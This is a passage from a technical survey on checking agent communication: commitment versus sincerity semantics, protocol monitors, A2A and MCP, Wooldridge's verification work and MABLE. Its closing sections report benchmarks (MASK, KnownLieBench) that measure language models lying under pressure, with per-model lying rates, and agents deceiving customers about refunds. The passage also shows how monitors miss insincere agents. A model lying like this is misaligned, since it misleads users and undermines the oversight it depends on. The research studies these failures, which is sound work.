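Enforcement is another difficulty. If Avi takes Bob's money and keeps the car, he may owe Bob compensation, but he can violate that commitment too. Chopra and Singh accept that Bob's only recourse is then outside the protocol, for instance in the courts. Singh gives this role to the group G, which in practice might mean a leader that the agents elect. Commitments and sincerity conditions both need such an authority if they are to be enforced. To enforce a sincerity condition, the authority has to find out what Avi believed, but to enforce his offer it needs to know only what he said and whether he delivered.

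Commitments don't require a shared record, but agents without one need a protocol that keeps their separate records compatible. The table for the car sale assumes that both agents can read both stores. However, messages take time to arrive, and *Tosca* (2017) warns that agents may reach incompatible conclusions about which commitments hold between them. A central record would prevent this, but in *Azorus* each agent instead works out the commitments from the messages it has sent and received. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) lets programmers write an agent in the same way whether the agents exchange messages or use a shared memory.

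### Public rules for agents with private beliefs

Avi still needs beliefs to decide what to offer and whether to accept Bob's reply. Commitment semantics is compatible with this, and several recent systems combine public protocols with agents that reason from private beliefs. These systems use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, in which a program stores beliefs and goals and follows plans when its beliefs or goals change.

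In *Argus* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2025), each agent has a local state, which contains the messages it has sent or received, and an internal state, which contains everything else it believes. Only the local state affects whether the agent may send a message. The protocol specifies which information the sender must already have from earlier messages and which it must supply for the first time. A component called an adapter checks these requirements before any message goes out.

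In the example of a university test, the teaching assistant may send the professor a grade only after receiving both the student's answer and the correct solution. The assistant decides the grade by its own reasoning. In the demonstration, a student called Galahad gives his favourite colour as blue when the solution is yellow, and the assistant awards him 0. An assistant programmed to grade more generously could have awarded him 1 without breaking the protocol. Once the assistant has sent a grade, however, it cannot send a different one for the same answer.

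Although the program stores both states as beliefs, the rules have a public semantics, because the messages alone determine the contents of the local state and the internal state has no effect on which messages are legal. However, Prakken assumes a single dialogue history, whereas Christie and colleagues use only the part of it that has reached the sender. To tell whether the assistant was allowed to send a grade, an observer must therefore know when the solution arrived, as well as when the professor sent it.

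*Orpheus* (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, 2025) builds agents on the same kind of protocol but organises their private reasoning around goals, instead of having them react to each message as it arrives. *Azorus* adds commitments. When a buyer pays on time, its seller ships the item if it privately believes the item is in stock and otherwise sends a refund. The protocol permits either message but not both, whatever the seller believes. A seller that refunds the full payment instead of shipping violates its commitment to ship but keeps its commitment to compensate the buyer. An observer who reads all the messages can work this out without checking the stock. The buyer can't do so from its own messages, because the payment and the refund pass between the bank and the seller.

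## Checking an interaction from its messages

An observer who has every message of a sale can work out who still owes what, but can't tell whether the seller meant what it said. Singh had argued in 1998, before he developed his three claims, that this limit should determine how designers define the meaning of messages. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents from different vendors can understand each other only if their language is a standard that correctly built agents follow.
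2. A standard is useful only if someone can test whether an agent follows it. When an interaction breaks down, it should be possible to find out which agent is at fault.
3. Vendors want to keep the workings of their agents secret, so the test has to use what the agents do in public, which mostly means their messages.
4. An agent's messages don't reveal what it believes or intends.
5. The standard must therefore define meaning in public terms.

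The claim that an untestable standard is useless seems too strong. If one firm builds both agents, a rule that agents assert only what they believe can still guide its programmers, and each agent can draw conclusions from what the other says. The claim is much more plausible for agents from competing vendors, the case Singh had in mind.

Singh's conclusion also allows a designer to use beliefs to build an agent whose public behaviour meets the standard. He even allows a protocol to require sincerity, as long as it supplies criteria for evaluating what an agent believes. One of his examples is a rule he labels "sincerity", which requires a seller to quote the same price to every buyer within a specified period. Anyone who sees all the quotes can check whether the seller has followed it. The rule is only a rough substitute for sincerity, since a seller who tells everyone the same lie obeys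 it, and an honest seller whose costs suddenly rise may have to break it.

In *Information-seeking agent dialogs with permissions and arguments*, Doutre, McBurney and colleagues likewise hold that there is in general no way to verify conditions on private mental states.

### Two sellers and one transcript

The fourth step of Singh's argument can be made precise with the belief rule, under which Avi may give an argument only if he believes all its premises. Avi has claimed *q*, "the car is safe", and Bob has asked why. Let d be the history up to this point, and let m be Avi's reply, the airbag argument. Then:

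- m ∈ P(K, d, Σ_Avi, Σ_Bob) if Σ_Avi = {*p*, if *p* then *q*}
- m ∉ P(K, d, Σ_Avi, Σ_Bob) if Σ_Avi = {if *p* then *q*}

So the reply is legal if Avi believes that the car has an airbag and illegal if he is guessing. In both cases the observer has the same rules, the same context K and the same transcript, which consists of d followed by m. Any method of reaching a verdict from this evidence must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict will be wrong in one of them. The observer can avoid a mistake only by declining to give a verdict.

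Deciding at random doesn't help the observer. If it accuses Avi with probability x, it wrongly accuses the sincere Avi with probability x and wrongly clears the guessing Avi with probability 1 − x, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Statistics about how sellers usually behave help only a little. If nine sellers in ten check for an airbag before they mention one, an observer who always trusts sellers will be right nine times in ten, but wrong about every seller who was guessing.

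The same reasoning applies to any move that is legal under one belief base and illegal under another, given four assumptions:

- As far as the observer knows, the agent could have either belief base. The argument fails if the observer already knows that Avi's owner inspected the car and gave him the result.
- The agent can send the message in both cases. If a trusted component blocked every argument with a premise that Avi didn't believe, the illegal case would never arise.
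- The two transcripts match in every respect that the observer can see, including timing. Avi might give himself away if he always took longer to reply when he was guessing.
- The observer has no other evidence, such as access to the agent's code.

A protocol with a belief rule can still contain many rules that an observer can check. For example, if the protocol also forbids Avi to speak twice in a row, an observer can tell when he breaks that rule without knowing what he believes. At any point in a dialogue, some moves are legal for every belief base, some are illegal for every belief base, and the legality of the rest depends on beliefs. If the protocol has a public semantics, the legality of a move never depends on beliefs, so an observer with K and the full history can judge every move.

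### Catching an agent in a contradiction

Later messages sometimes reveal that an agent was insincere. Suppose the belief rule covers claims as well as arguments, and Avi tells Bob that the car has an airbag, then tells another buyer, Carol, that it doesn't. Either message could be sincere on its own, but if Avi's beliefs are consistent and didn't change between the two, he broke the rule in at least one of them, though the observer can't tell which.

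FIPA ACL provides a less obvious example. An agent must believe something to inform another agent of it, and must have no view on it to ask whether it is true. If Avi informs Bob that the car has an airbag and immediately asks him whether it has one, Avi has broken one of these preconditions unless he changed his mind in between.

In general, the observer can cross out possible belief bases, as Bob did earlier to learn what Avi believed. Bob assumed that Avi was following the rules, but the observer is testing this. If no belief base is left, Avi has broken a rule.

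The method works only if Avi's beliefs stay the same. If he can change his mind at any time, two contradictory messages can both pass, because each needs only some belief base that would have made it legal when he sent it. The method also fails if the rules allow conflicting beliefs. Under the confident attitude of Parsons and colleagues, an agent with arguments for both *f* and not-*f* may claim both.

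Even under favourable assumptions, the method catches insincere agents only when they are careless. If Avi is insincere but always says what a sincere Avi would have said, the transcript is the same as a sincere Avi's, and waiting for more messages won't expose the insincerity.

### A monitor for a public protocol

If the protocol has a public semantics, a simple program can do the checking. This program, a monitor, needs the rules, K and the messages in order. It starts with an empty history and empty commitment stores, and repeats three steps for each message:

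1. Work out which moves are legal, given K, the history and the stores.
2. Compare the message with these moves, and report the sender if it isn't among them.
3. If the message is legal, add it to the history and update the stores.

The set of legal moves may be infinite, since an agent can often claim any statement. In practice, the monitor would test whether each message it receives satisfies the rules.

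The designer also has to decide what happens after an illegal move. In the model of Johnson and colleagues, once a move breaks the rules, the dialogue can never become legal again. A milder option is for the monitor to report the move and then continue as though nobody had made it.

To see the milder version at work, take the five locutions from the car dialogue and add four rules:

- An agent may challenge or concede only a statement to which the other agent is committed.
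- After a challenge, the next move must be an argument or a retraction by the challenged agent.
- An agent may retract only a statement to which it is committed.
- An agent may not commit itself to a statement while it is committed to the negation.

Avi and Bob then have the following exchange, in which an agent may make several moves in a row. Bob at first accepts that the car has an airbag, but later finds the manufacturer's specification, which doesn't list one.

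| | Move | Verdict | Avi's store afterwards | Bob's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avi claims *q* | legal | {*q*} | ∅ |
| 2 | Bob asks why *q* | legal, because Avi is committed to *q* | unchanged | ∅ |
| 3 | Avi gives the airbag argument | legal, because it answers the challenge | {*q*, *p*, if *p* then *q*} | ∅ |
| 4 | Bob concedes *p* | legal, because Avi is committed to *p* | unchanged | {*p*} |
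| 5 | Bob claims not-*p* | **illegal**, because Bob is still committed to *p* | unchanged | {*p*} |
| 6 | Bob retracts *p* | legal, because Bob is committed to *p* | unchanged | ∅ |
| 7 | Bob claims not-*p* | legal | unchanged | {not-*p*} |

Bob may change his mind, but he has to retract his concession first. He breaks this rule at move 5 and then makes the same claim legally at move 7.

The monitor would give the same verdicts whether Avi believed the claim about the airbag or was guessing. It reports only Bob, even though Bob may be right about the car and Avi may have misled him.

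This monitor needs little computation because the last rule compares a statement only with its exact negation. If the rule instead forbade commitments that can't all be true together, the monitor would have to test whole sets of statements for consistency, which is NP-complete in propositional logic.

### Who can check which rule

The agents themselves can check some rules that an observer can't. The following table assumes that everyone has the complete history.

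| The rule depends on | Example | Can the sender check it? | Can the receiver? | Can an observer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no beliefs and no K | Bob may not claim not-*p* while he is committed to *p* | yes | yes | yes |
| the sender's beliefs | Avi may use only premises that he believes | yes | no | no |
| the receiver's beliefs | Avi may tell Bob only things that Bob does not already believe | no | yes | no |
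| K | Avi may not use a premise that contradicts the agreed specification | if it can read K | if it can read K | if it can read K |

An agent may be able to tell that a rule was broken without being able to prove it to others. If Avi used a premise he didn't believe, he knows this, but he has no reason to admit it. When a rule depends on the receiver's beliefs, Avi can break it without realising. Bob, the receiver, can then complain that he already knew what Avi told him, but an observer has only Bob's word for that, and a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about any message.

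If a rule depends on both agents' beliefs at once, as in the inquiry dialogues of Parsons and colleagues, none of the three can check it alone.

A designer can sometimes make a private condition checkable by keeping the relevant information outside the agents. In an example from Doutre and colleagues, a hospital in Brussels is treating an unconscious British patient, and the hospital's agent asks the agent of his London doctor for his medical history. The London agent may provide sensitive information only if the hospital has permission to see it. The London agent's knowledge base contains these permissions, so someone who saw only the messages could not tell whether the agent was allowed to answer.

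In Doutre and colleagues' system, agents communicate through a shared data store. In the simplest version, each agent has a controller, a separate component that keeps a record about the agent and checks each operation against a common set of rules before the operation takes effect. If the record includes the hospital's permissions, the controller can block an unauthorised answer. This works well for permissions because whoever grants one can record it. The controller couldn't check Avi's belief about the airbag this way, since it would have to rely on Avi to report the belief honestly.

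### Incomplete and conflicting records

A monitor can also misjudge whether agents followed a public protocol if its record of the messages is wrong. Suppose move 6 in the car dialogue, Bob's retraction, never reaches the monitor. The monitor will then report move 7 as illegal, although Bob followed the rules. It will make the same mistake if the two messages arrive in the wrong order. If the retraction arrives twice, the monitor will report the second copy as illegal, because by then Bob has nothing to retract.

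Numbering the messages solves the problems of order and duplication. It also lets the monitor detect that a message is missing, but not what it contained. If message 6 is missing, the monitor should report that it can't judge message 7. An agent could exploit this by skipping a number and claiming the network lost the message, so the designer may want receivers to acknowledge each message they get.

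Messages on private channels cause both false accusations and missed violations. If Bob phones Avi and releases him from his commitment to deliver the car, the monitor will later report a violation that did not occur. If Avi has to quote everyone the same price but quotes Carol a higher one in a private message, the monitor will miss the violation. A protocol can stipulate that only messages on the monitored channel count, so that Bob's phone call has no effect, but this won't help the monitor detect the private quote.

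The two agents can also disagree about their commitments even when neither has broken a rule. Suppose a seller may withdraw an offer at any time before the buyer accepts it. Avi offers Bob the car and then withdraws the offer, but Bob sends his acceptance before the withdrawal reaches him.

| Agent | Order of events in its own record | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Avi | offer sent, withdrawal sent, acceptance received | no sale |
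| Bob | offer received, acceptance sent, withdrawal received | sale |

Both agents have applied the rule correctly to what they have seen. If Bob demands the car, Avi will think Bob has violated a commitment, but Bob will not. The reverse is true if Avi sells the car to Carol. An observer can't settle the dispute by the order in which it received the messages, because that order may differ from the one each agent saw.

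The designer could stipulate that a withdrawal takes effect only when Bob receives it. Bob's acceptance would then create a sale, and Avi could work this out if every message stated the last message its sender had received. But only Bob knows what he has received, so he could read the withdrawal, pretend he hadn't, and accept anyway.

Another solution is for the sale to take effect only when Avi confirms the acceptance. If Avi has already withdrawn the offer, he doesn't confirm, and both agents conclude that there is no sale. The disadvantages are an extra message and some uncertainty for Bob, since Avi can back out until he confirms. The agents' records will still differ while the confirmation is on its way, but Avi will already recognise that he owes Bob the car. This is less dangerous than the opposite case, where Bob counts on a delivery that Avi doesn't think he owes.

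Even with perfect records, a monitor cannot fully check a promise that has no deadline. If Avi promises to deliver the car but gives no date, the monitor can confirm that he has kept his promise but never that he has broken it. If he promises never to sell the car to anyone else, a sale to Carol proves a violation, but no finite record proves that he has kept his promise. Deadlines make both promises checkable, but the agents need to agree on a clock and on whether a message counts from when it is sent or when it arrives.

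### Agent2Agent

Current protocols for agents built on language models do well on some of these tests. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a client agent sends a request to a remote agent, which either replies directly or creates a task and reports on its progress. The specification treats agents as opaque, so they can work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client gets only a card describing the remote agent, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

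The card is a public document that includes the agent's skills and optional features. A task can be submitted, working, or waiting for input or authorisation. Its terminal states are completed, failed, canceled and rejected. A2A's *life of a task*, an older page of the project's documentation, adds that a task in a terminal state can't restart.

An observer can check the form of the messages and the order of the states, but not whether the states describe what the agent is doing:

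| Question about an A2A exchange | Can the messages answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does each part of a message contain exactly one of text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data? | yes |
| Does a stream of task updates begin with the task and close when the task reaches a terminal state? | yes |
| Does the agent refuse new messages about a task that has ended? | yes |
| Is the agent really working on a task that it reports as "working"? | no |
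| Did the agent try to cancel a task when the client asked it to? | not if the task continued |
| Did a "completed" task succeed? | only if the request included a test that others can apply to the result |

Developers already test some of the rules about format and behaviour. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports that a Java toolkit for A2A passes the protocol's test kit on all three standard ways to carry messages. Its developers also test whether it works with other toolkits. Such tests show that the software handles the protocol correctly, but not that an agent built with it reports its progress truthfully.

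These rules depend on what the agents have sent and declared, so this part of A2A has a public semantics. It isn't fully context-independent if we treat the card as part of K. A client may request a stream of updates if the agent's card lists streaming, and otherwise the agent must return an error, so the same request can be acceptable to one agent and not to another. An agent may also show authenticated clients a more detailed card, and an observer who hasn't seen that card may be unable to tell whether some requests are acceptable.

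A2A has some features that help a monitor work with incomplete records. Agents must stream events in the order they occurred, and every message has an identifier that can reveal duplicates. But a client that loses its connection may miss some status messages, and a notification sent to a client's web address may arrive more than once. According to the specification, clients should not rely on messages for critical information, and agents should return results as separate objects called artifacts.

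The history stored with a task is an even weaker record. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in it, and may leave out messages from before the task began. If Bob's agent asks Avi's agent for a car and they then disagree about what Avi promised, an auditor who requests the task history gets only the messages Avi's agent chose to keep. To run a monitor on A2A, someone therefore has to record the messages as they pass, or the agents have to agree separately on what to keep.

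### The Model Context Protocol

Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools, such as a search engine or a database, that run on a server. The July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions and the opening exchange that identified the client and server to each other. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, and names the tool in a header. A gateway between the client and the server can route or authorise a request by reading only its headers.

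A monitor can therefore check much of a request without following the conversation from the start, but it still needs some history. If a tool needs more information during a call, the server returns a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. To check the second call, the monitor has to compare it with the first.

A server that needs to keep state between calls can give the client a handle, a label that the client's model passes back later as an ordinary argument. The observer can see the handle but not the state stored under it. If the server rejects a later call because of that state, the observer can't tell from the messages alone whether the rejection was correct.

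Many simpler violations are easy to detect. A draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) schema lists errors for unknown tools, invalid arguments and attempts to cancel a task that has already ended. Another draft page of the MCP specification prohibits any response to a notification, which is a one-way message without an ID. In *Tasks*, an MCP extension for long-running work, a server may answer a tool call with a task that the client can check on later. A monitor can verify that the client declared support for this, but the server decides case by case whether to create a task, so the monitor cannot count either choice as a violation.

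The Model Context Protocol still depends on context after the removal of sessions, because a session concerns the history of an exchange rather than K. According to *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the list of available tools no longer varies between connections, but the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still allows it to vary with the authorisation that accompanies the request. An observer who doesn't know what the client has permission to use can't tell whether the server was right to leave a tool off the list.

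### What the text of a message means

Suppose Avi's agent sends Bob's agent an A2A message with the text "I can let you have the car for $4,000". This could be an offer, a report of the current price or a rough estimate. Bob's agent pays, and Avi's agent replies that the price has gone up.

A monitor for A2A can confirm that both messages had the right format and belonged to an open task, but not that Avi broke a commitment. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, defines the text of a message as a string and structured data as any JSON value. A message's role shows only whether the client or the remote agent sent it. No standard field marks the message as an offer, a claim or a question.

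A2A defines no locutions for what agents say inside a task. MCP is somewhat more specific, because a call names a tool and supplies arguments, but the protocol doesn't define what calling a tool named "reserve_car" commits anyone to. Both protocols have the testable rules Singh demanded, largely because they leave out the part of meaning he wanted those rules to define.

The sentence about the car still has a meaning. English usage rules out most interpretations, and a court might decide that Avi had made an offer. But the court would be relying on conventions outside the protocol, and two language models could easily interpret the sentence differently before any court ruled on it.

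Agents could settle the matter in advance with an extension. A2A lets an agent declare on its card that clients must understand and follow a particular extension. Two car dealers could define one that requires every offer to include structured data giving the locution, item, price and deadline, and that specifies the resulting commitment. A monitor could then process this data and ignore the text. The extension should also specify whether the text or the data counts if they conflict, because Avi's model might write "$3,500" in the text and 4000 in the data.

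Alternatively, the dealers could keep writing in plain English and agree to have a particular language model classify each message. If they fix the version of the model and make it give the same output for the same input, anyone with the messages and the model can reproduce its classifications. The meaning would then be public even where the model misclassifies a message, and the dealers would have to decide beforehand whether to be bound by its mistakes.

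## Checking a rule about beliefs by examining the agent

An observer who sees only the messages can't tell whether Avi believes what he says, but an auditor who can also read Avi's program might be able to. Programmers often prove that a program will never, for example, divide by zero. If believing *p* is a definite state of Avi's program, an auditor can try to prove in the same way that Avi never informs anyone of *p* unless he is in that state. The semantics would still be private, but someone other than Avi could check that he was obeying the rules.

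### Conformance as a question about programs

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) asks when an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to the semantics of its language. The semantics sets a condition for sending each message, and the agent's program conforms if that condition holds every time it sends a message in the language. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) treats each condition as a specification that the sender's program has to meet, which makes checking conformance an ordinary problem of program verification.

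This is difficult from the start for FIPA ACL, because its conditions refer to beliefs and intentions, and Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that nobody yet understood how to attribute such states to programs. A program has variables and a line it is executing, and until someone specifies which combinations of these amount to believing *p*, the auditor has nothing to prove. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory *computationally grounded* if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete model of computation.

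Grounding makes the question of whether an agent conforms precise, but it may still be unanswerable. Any program that sends no messages can be extended with a final line that informs Bob of something false. If the rule is that agents may inform others only of what they know, the extended program conforms exactly when the original one never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes, so no general method can determine conformance either. An auditor can still check many particular programs, and can check any program with a finite number of states by examining every state.

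Even a single message can be hard to check. Suppose Avi believes whatever follows from his belief base in propositional logic, and he claims *q*. To show that he doesn't believe *q*, the auditor needs an assignment of truth values that makes everything in the belief base true and *q* false. Such an assignment is easy to verify once found, but there may be a huge number of candidates. Deciding whether *q* follows from the belief base is co-NP-complete, and no known method solves every case efficiently. An online summary of Wooldridge's 1998 paper reports results of this kind for two example frameworks that ground meaning in program states, though it doesn't reproduce the proofs.

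### Knowledge as information in a program's state

Wooldridge's 1999 solution replaces belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed systems. An agent's *local state* consists of the line its program has reached and the current values of its variables. A *global state* consists of the local states of all the agents. Agent i can't distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. Agent i knows φ, written K_i φ, if φ is true in every global state it can't distinguish from the actual one.

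We can apply this to the used car by treating the car as part of the system. Suppose Avi's program looks up the car in a database and stores whether the entry lists an airbag.

| Possible situations | Does Avi know *p* when the entry lists an airbag? |
|---|---|
| The entry lists an airbag and the car has one; or it lists none and the car has none | yes |
| As above, but the entry may also list an airbag when the car has none | no |

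If the database can be wrong, Avi doesn't know that the car has an airbag, even when it does. His local state would be the same if the entry were mistaken.

Under this definition, Wooldridge says, the agent must carry the information, which depends on how its states relate to the rest of the system. Avi doesn't need to keep a list of beliefs or have a variable called "airbag", so an auditor can apply the definition to a program whose author never thought about beliefs. To apply it to a statement about the outside world, however, the auditor needs a description of that world as well as Avi's code. The answer in the table depends on whether that description includes database errors.

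Wooldridge uses this definition in a small language that he intends as a proof of concept. It has four message types, each with a condition on the sender:

- *inform* φ: the sender knows φ.
- *ask-whether* φ: the sender knows neither φ nor not-φ.
- *commit* to an action before φ: the sender knows that it will perform the action before φ becomes true.
- *refrain* from an action until φ: the sender knows that it will not perform the action until φ becomes true.

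In symbols, the rule for *inform* is:

do_i(inform_i,j(φ)) ⇒ K_i φ

So whenever i informs j that φ, i knows φ. This rule is stricter than a sincerity condition, which requires only that an agent believe what it says, because an agent can only know what is true. If Avi honestly relies on a mistaken database entry, he meets the sincerity condition but breaks Wooldridge's rule. Buyers might welcome the stricter rule, but few sellers could follow it for facts about the outside world. An agent can follow it much more easily for facts about its own variables, as in Wooldridge's example.

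### An eight-line program

The example is a program for agent i, which communicates with agent j and has one variable, *x*:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | set *x* to 5 |
| 1 | if *x* = 5, go to line 3 |
| 2 | inform j that *x* ≠ 5 |
| 3 | promise j to refrain from informing it that *x* > 6 until *x* = 7 |
| 4 | if *x* > 6, go to line 7 |
| 5 | add 1 to *x* |
| 6 | go to line 4 |
| 7 | inform j that *x* > 6 |

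Wooldridge states that this program conforms and sketches how to prove it. The program is short enough to trace by hand.

Line 0 sets *x* to 5, so line 1 jumps to line 3 and the program never sends the message in line 2. The program makes its promise at line 3. Since 5 is not greater than 6, it continues to line 5, which raises *x* to 6, and returns to line 4. Because 6 is still not greater than 6, the loop repeats and *x* becomes 7. Line 4 then jumps to line 7, where the program informs j that *x* > 6.

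Two messages need checking. When the program sends the one in line 7, *x* is 7. An agent's variables are part of its local state, so *x* is 7 in every global state that *i* can't distinguish from this one. Therefore *x* > 6 in all of them, which means *i* knows that *x* > 6.

For the promise in line 3, i must know what it will do. It has reached line 3 with *x* = 5, and no other agent can change *x*. Whatever the other agents are doing, i will go round the loop twice and won't send the message in line 7 before *x* is 7. So i knows it will keep its promise.

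Changing the starting value can break the promise without making any of the program's statements false. Suppose line 0 sets *x* to 8. The program informs j that *x* ≠ 5, which it knows. It then makes its promise, jumps from line 4 to line 7 and informs j that *x* > 6. It knows this too, but *x* has never been 7, so the program has broken its promise. An auditor who has the code can predict this at line 3, whereas an observer would have to wait for the last message and also know the value of *x*.

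### Model checking in MABLE

Proofs by hand are impractical for longer programs. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed that they could be replaced by a model checker, a tool that searches every possible run of a system for one that violates a given claim. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, describe the resulting language, MABLE, in full. It resembles C, but each agent has explicit data structures for its beliefs, desires and intentions. A compiler translates the agents and the claims about them into the input format of SPIN, an existing model checker.

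In MABLE, an agent's beliefs are a set of stored facts. An agent believes that *a* = 10 if this fact is in its set. Sets can be nested, so an agent can also have beliefs about another agent's beliefs. The programmer defines the conditions for each message type in a separate file, and can therefore test the same agents under different semantics.

The first case study has two agents. The program gives agent 1 the beliefs *a* = 10, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, and agent 2 three beliefs about other variables. Each agent picks one of its beliefs, without any rule for which, and informs the other of it. The claim to check is:

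*At every point in every run, if agent 1 is about to inform agent 2 that* a *= 10, then agent 1 believes that* a *= 10.*

MABLE confirms this. Wooldridge and colleagues then delete the line that gives agent 1 the belief that *a* = 10, and let agents send *inform* messages unconditionally. The claim now fails, because in some runs agent 1 sends that message without holding the belief. When a claim fails, the tool supplies a run that violates it, which shows the developer where the problem is. The claim covers the sincerity part of FIPA's precondition for *inform*, but not the part about the receiver.

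MABLE can also enforce sincerity. If the file makes belief a precondition of *inform*, an agent that tries to send a message it doesn't believe has to wait until it believes it. It may wait forever, and the agent expecting the message may then be stuck too.

The tool has both agents' programs, so it can also check claims about the receiver. Wooldridge and colleagues verify that a credulous agent, one that believes whatever others tell it, eventually believes that *a* = 10 after receiving the message. An auditor with both programs could likewise check a rule that depends on both agents' beliefs.

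For this kind of check, the auditor needs the agent's source code, which a vendor may not want to disclose. The auditor doesn't need to know what the agent believes at a particular time, because the check covers every state the program can reach. Avi's owner could therefore show the code to a trusted auditor and keep the contents of Σ_Avi secret. Bob would also need some assurance that the program he is dealing with is the one the auditor checked.

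The system must also have a finite number of states, and in practice not too many. Forty independent yes-or-no beliefs allow about a trillion combinations. Wooldridge and colleagues considered giving MABLE the features of an object-oriented language like Java, but decided against it because the number of states would have made verification almost impossible. Their second case study, in which a manager assigns a task to one of two bidders, is about 250 lines long.

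Finally, the system must be closed, so a MABLE program can't receive input from outside while it runs. To check Avi, the auditor would have to write a program that stands in for his buyers. The result would cover only the behaviour this program can produce, so it should be able to send any message a real buyer might.

### Which states count as beliefs

An auditor who has an agent's code must still decide which of its states are beliefs. Singh raised this objection in his 1998 article. If an agent believes that it is raining only when a data structure called "beliefs" contains the word "raining", most practical agents believe nothing, because they have no such data structure. Two agents with identical "beliefs" structures might still behave differently because of the rest of their code. And if no explicit representation is necessary, people can claim whatever they like about an agent's beliefs.

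Suppose Avi's program estimates from photographs how likely it is that the car has an airbag, and stores the result as a score of 80 out of 100. It adds $300 to the price of any car that scores above 50. It also has a list called "beliefs", which is empty. Avi informs Bob that the car has an airbag. Here are four ways to decide whether he believes it:

| Avi believes *p* if | Does he believe it? | Is his message sincere? |
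|---|---|---|
| the score is above 50 | yes | yes |
| the score is at least 95 | no | no |
| the list "beliefs" contains *p* | no | no |
| he sets his price as though *p* were true | yes | yes |

The program is in the same state in every row. Reading more of the code won't help the auditor choose between the rows, since the disagreement is about what "believes" should mean.

A standard could settle this by choosing one of these mappings and requiring everyone to use it. This would make the rule checkable, but depending on the mapping, agents may be able to satisfy the rule easily without being any more honest. Under MABLE's mapping, a programmer can add a line before each message that inserts its content into the agent's set of beliefs. The model checker will then certify that the agent never says anything it doesn't believe, whatever messages it sends. Singh similarly complained that mental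 semantics in general would let a designer establish compliance by adding a comment that the program is correct.

A better mapping would also require beliefs to come from evidence and to affect what the agent does, such as the price it asks. But the more the standard requires, the more it dictates how vendors build their agents.

Wooldridge's definition of knowledge is less vulnerable to this objection. Avi can't come to know that the car has an airbag by writing it in a list, because the car would still lack one in some situations he can't distinguish from the actual one. The programmer's labels don't affect whether he knows it. The auditor must decide which situations are possible, but people can argue about that using evidence, such as error counts from the database. But this kind of knowledge isn't belief, so the definition doesn't help verify rules about sincerity.

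Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), including Wooldridge, concede that there is no general way to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to arbitrary programs. They instead give a semantics for communication in a particular agent programming language. This is reasonable for a firm that writes all its agents in that language, but much less useful in an open market, where Singh's objection seems right.

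### Asking a language model what it believes

If Avi runs on an open-weight language model, an auditor can have his entire program and read every number in its internal state. But the program contains no set of stored facts like those in MABLE, and researchers have no agreed way to map those numbers to beliefs. The auditor also can't test every possible input, because there are far too many.

Wooldridge's definition applies to language models, but it gives odd results. If Avi's prompt includes a specification that is always correct, then by this definition Avi knows everything that follows from it, even if the model overlooks the relevant line. The contents of his prompt are therefore a poor guide to whether he is being sincere.

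Researchers therefore tend to define a model's beliefs by its answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it has no reason to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts this belief and the model intends the receiver to accept it as true.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a statement with a known truth value, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

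1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a role in which the truth would be inconvenient.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral ones.

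The researchers tested 30 models and listed lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Developers have since released several newer generations, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The finding that accuracy and honesty did not improve together may stay relevant for longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

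Ren and colleagues checked their method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdicts matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is reassuring, but the second check relies on the same assumption as the benchmark, that a model tells the truth when it is not under pressure. Neither would detect a model that lied consistently in neutral conversations.

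MASK is also more lenient than a sincerity condition. Suppose Avi tells Bob that the car has an airbag. The verdicts compare as follows:

| Avi's neutral answers | MASK's verdict | Under a sincerity condition |
|---|---|---|
| The car has an airbag | honest | legal |
| The car has no airbag | lie | illegal |
| He doesn't know, or his answers conflict | no belief, so not a lie | illegal |

The last row describes the case where Avi is only guessing, and the benchmark's lying rate will miss his violation. An auditor checking a sincerity condition would also have to count firm claims made without a belief. The benchmark doesn't count misleading omissions, but a sincerity condition doesn't forbid them either.

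### Testing agents that serve a company

A customer-service agent usually gets the relevant facts from its prompt or its tools. In one category of MASK examples, the system prompt provides the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this category includes no questions about belief because the model has already been given the facts. Omitting those questions assumes that the model has understood what it read.

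*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests that assumption. It introduces KnownLieBench, in which an agent deals with customers whose interests conflict with its company's. For example, a customer may be entitled to a refund on her card while the company would rather keep the money. The agent first receives the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what she is entitled to. The benchmark scores the agent's honesty only if the agent answers this question correctly.

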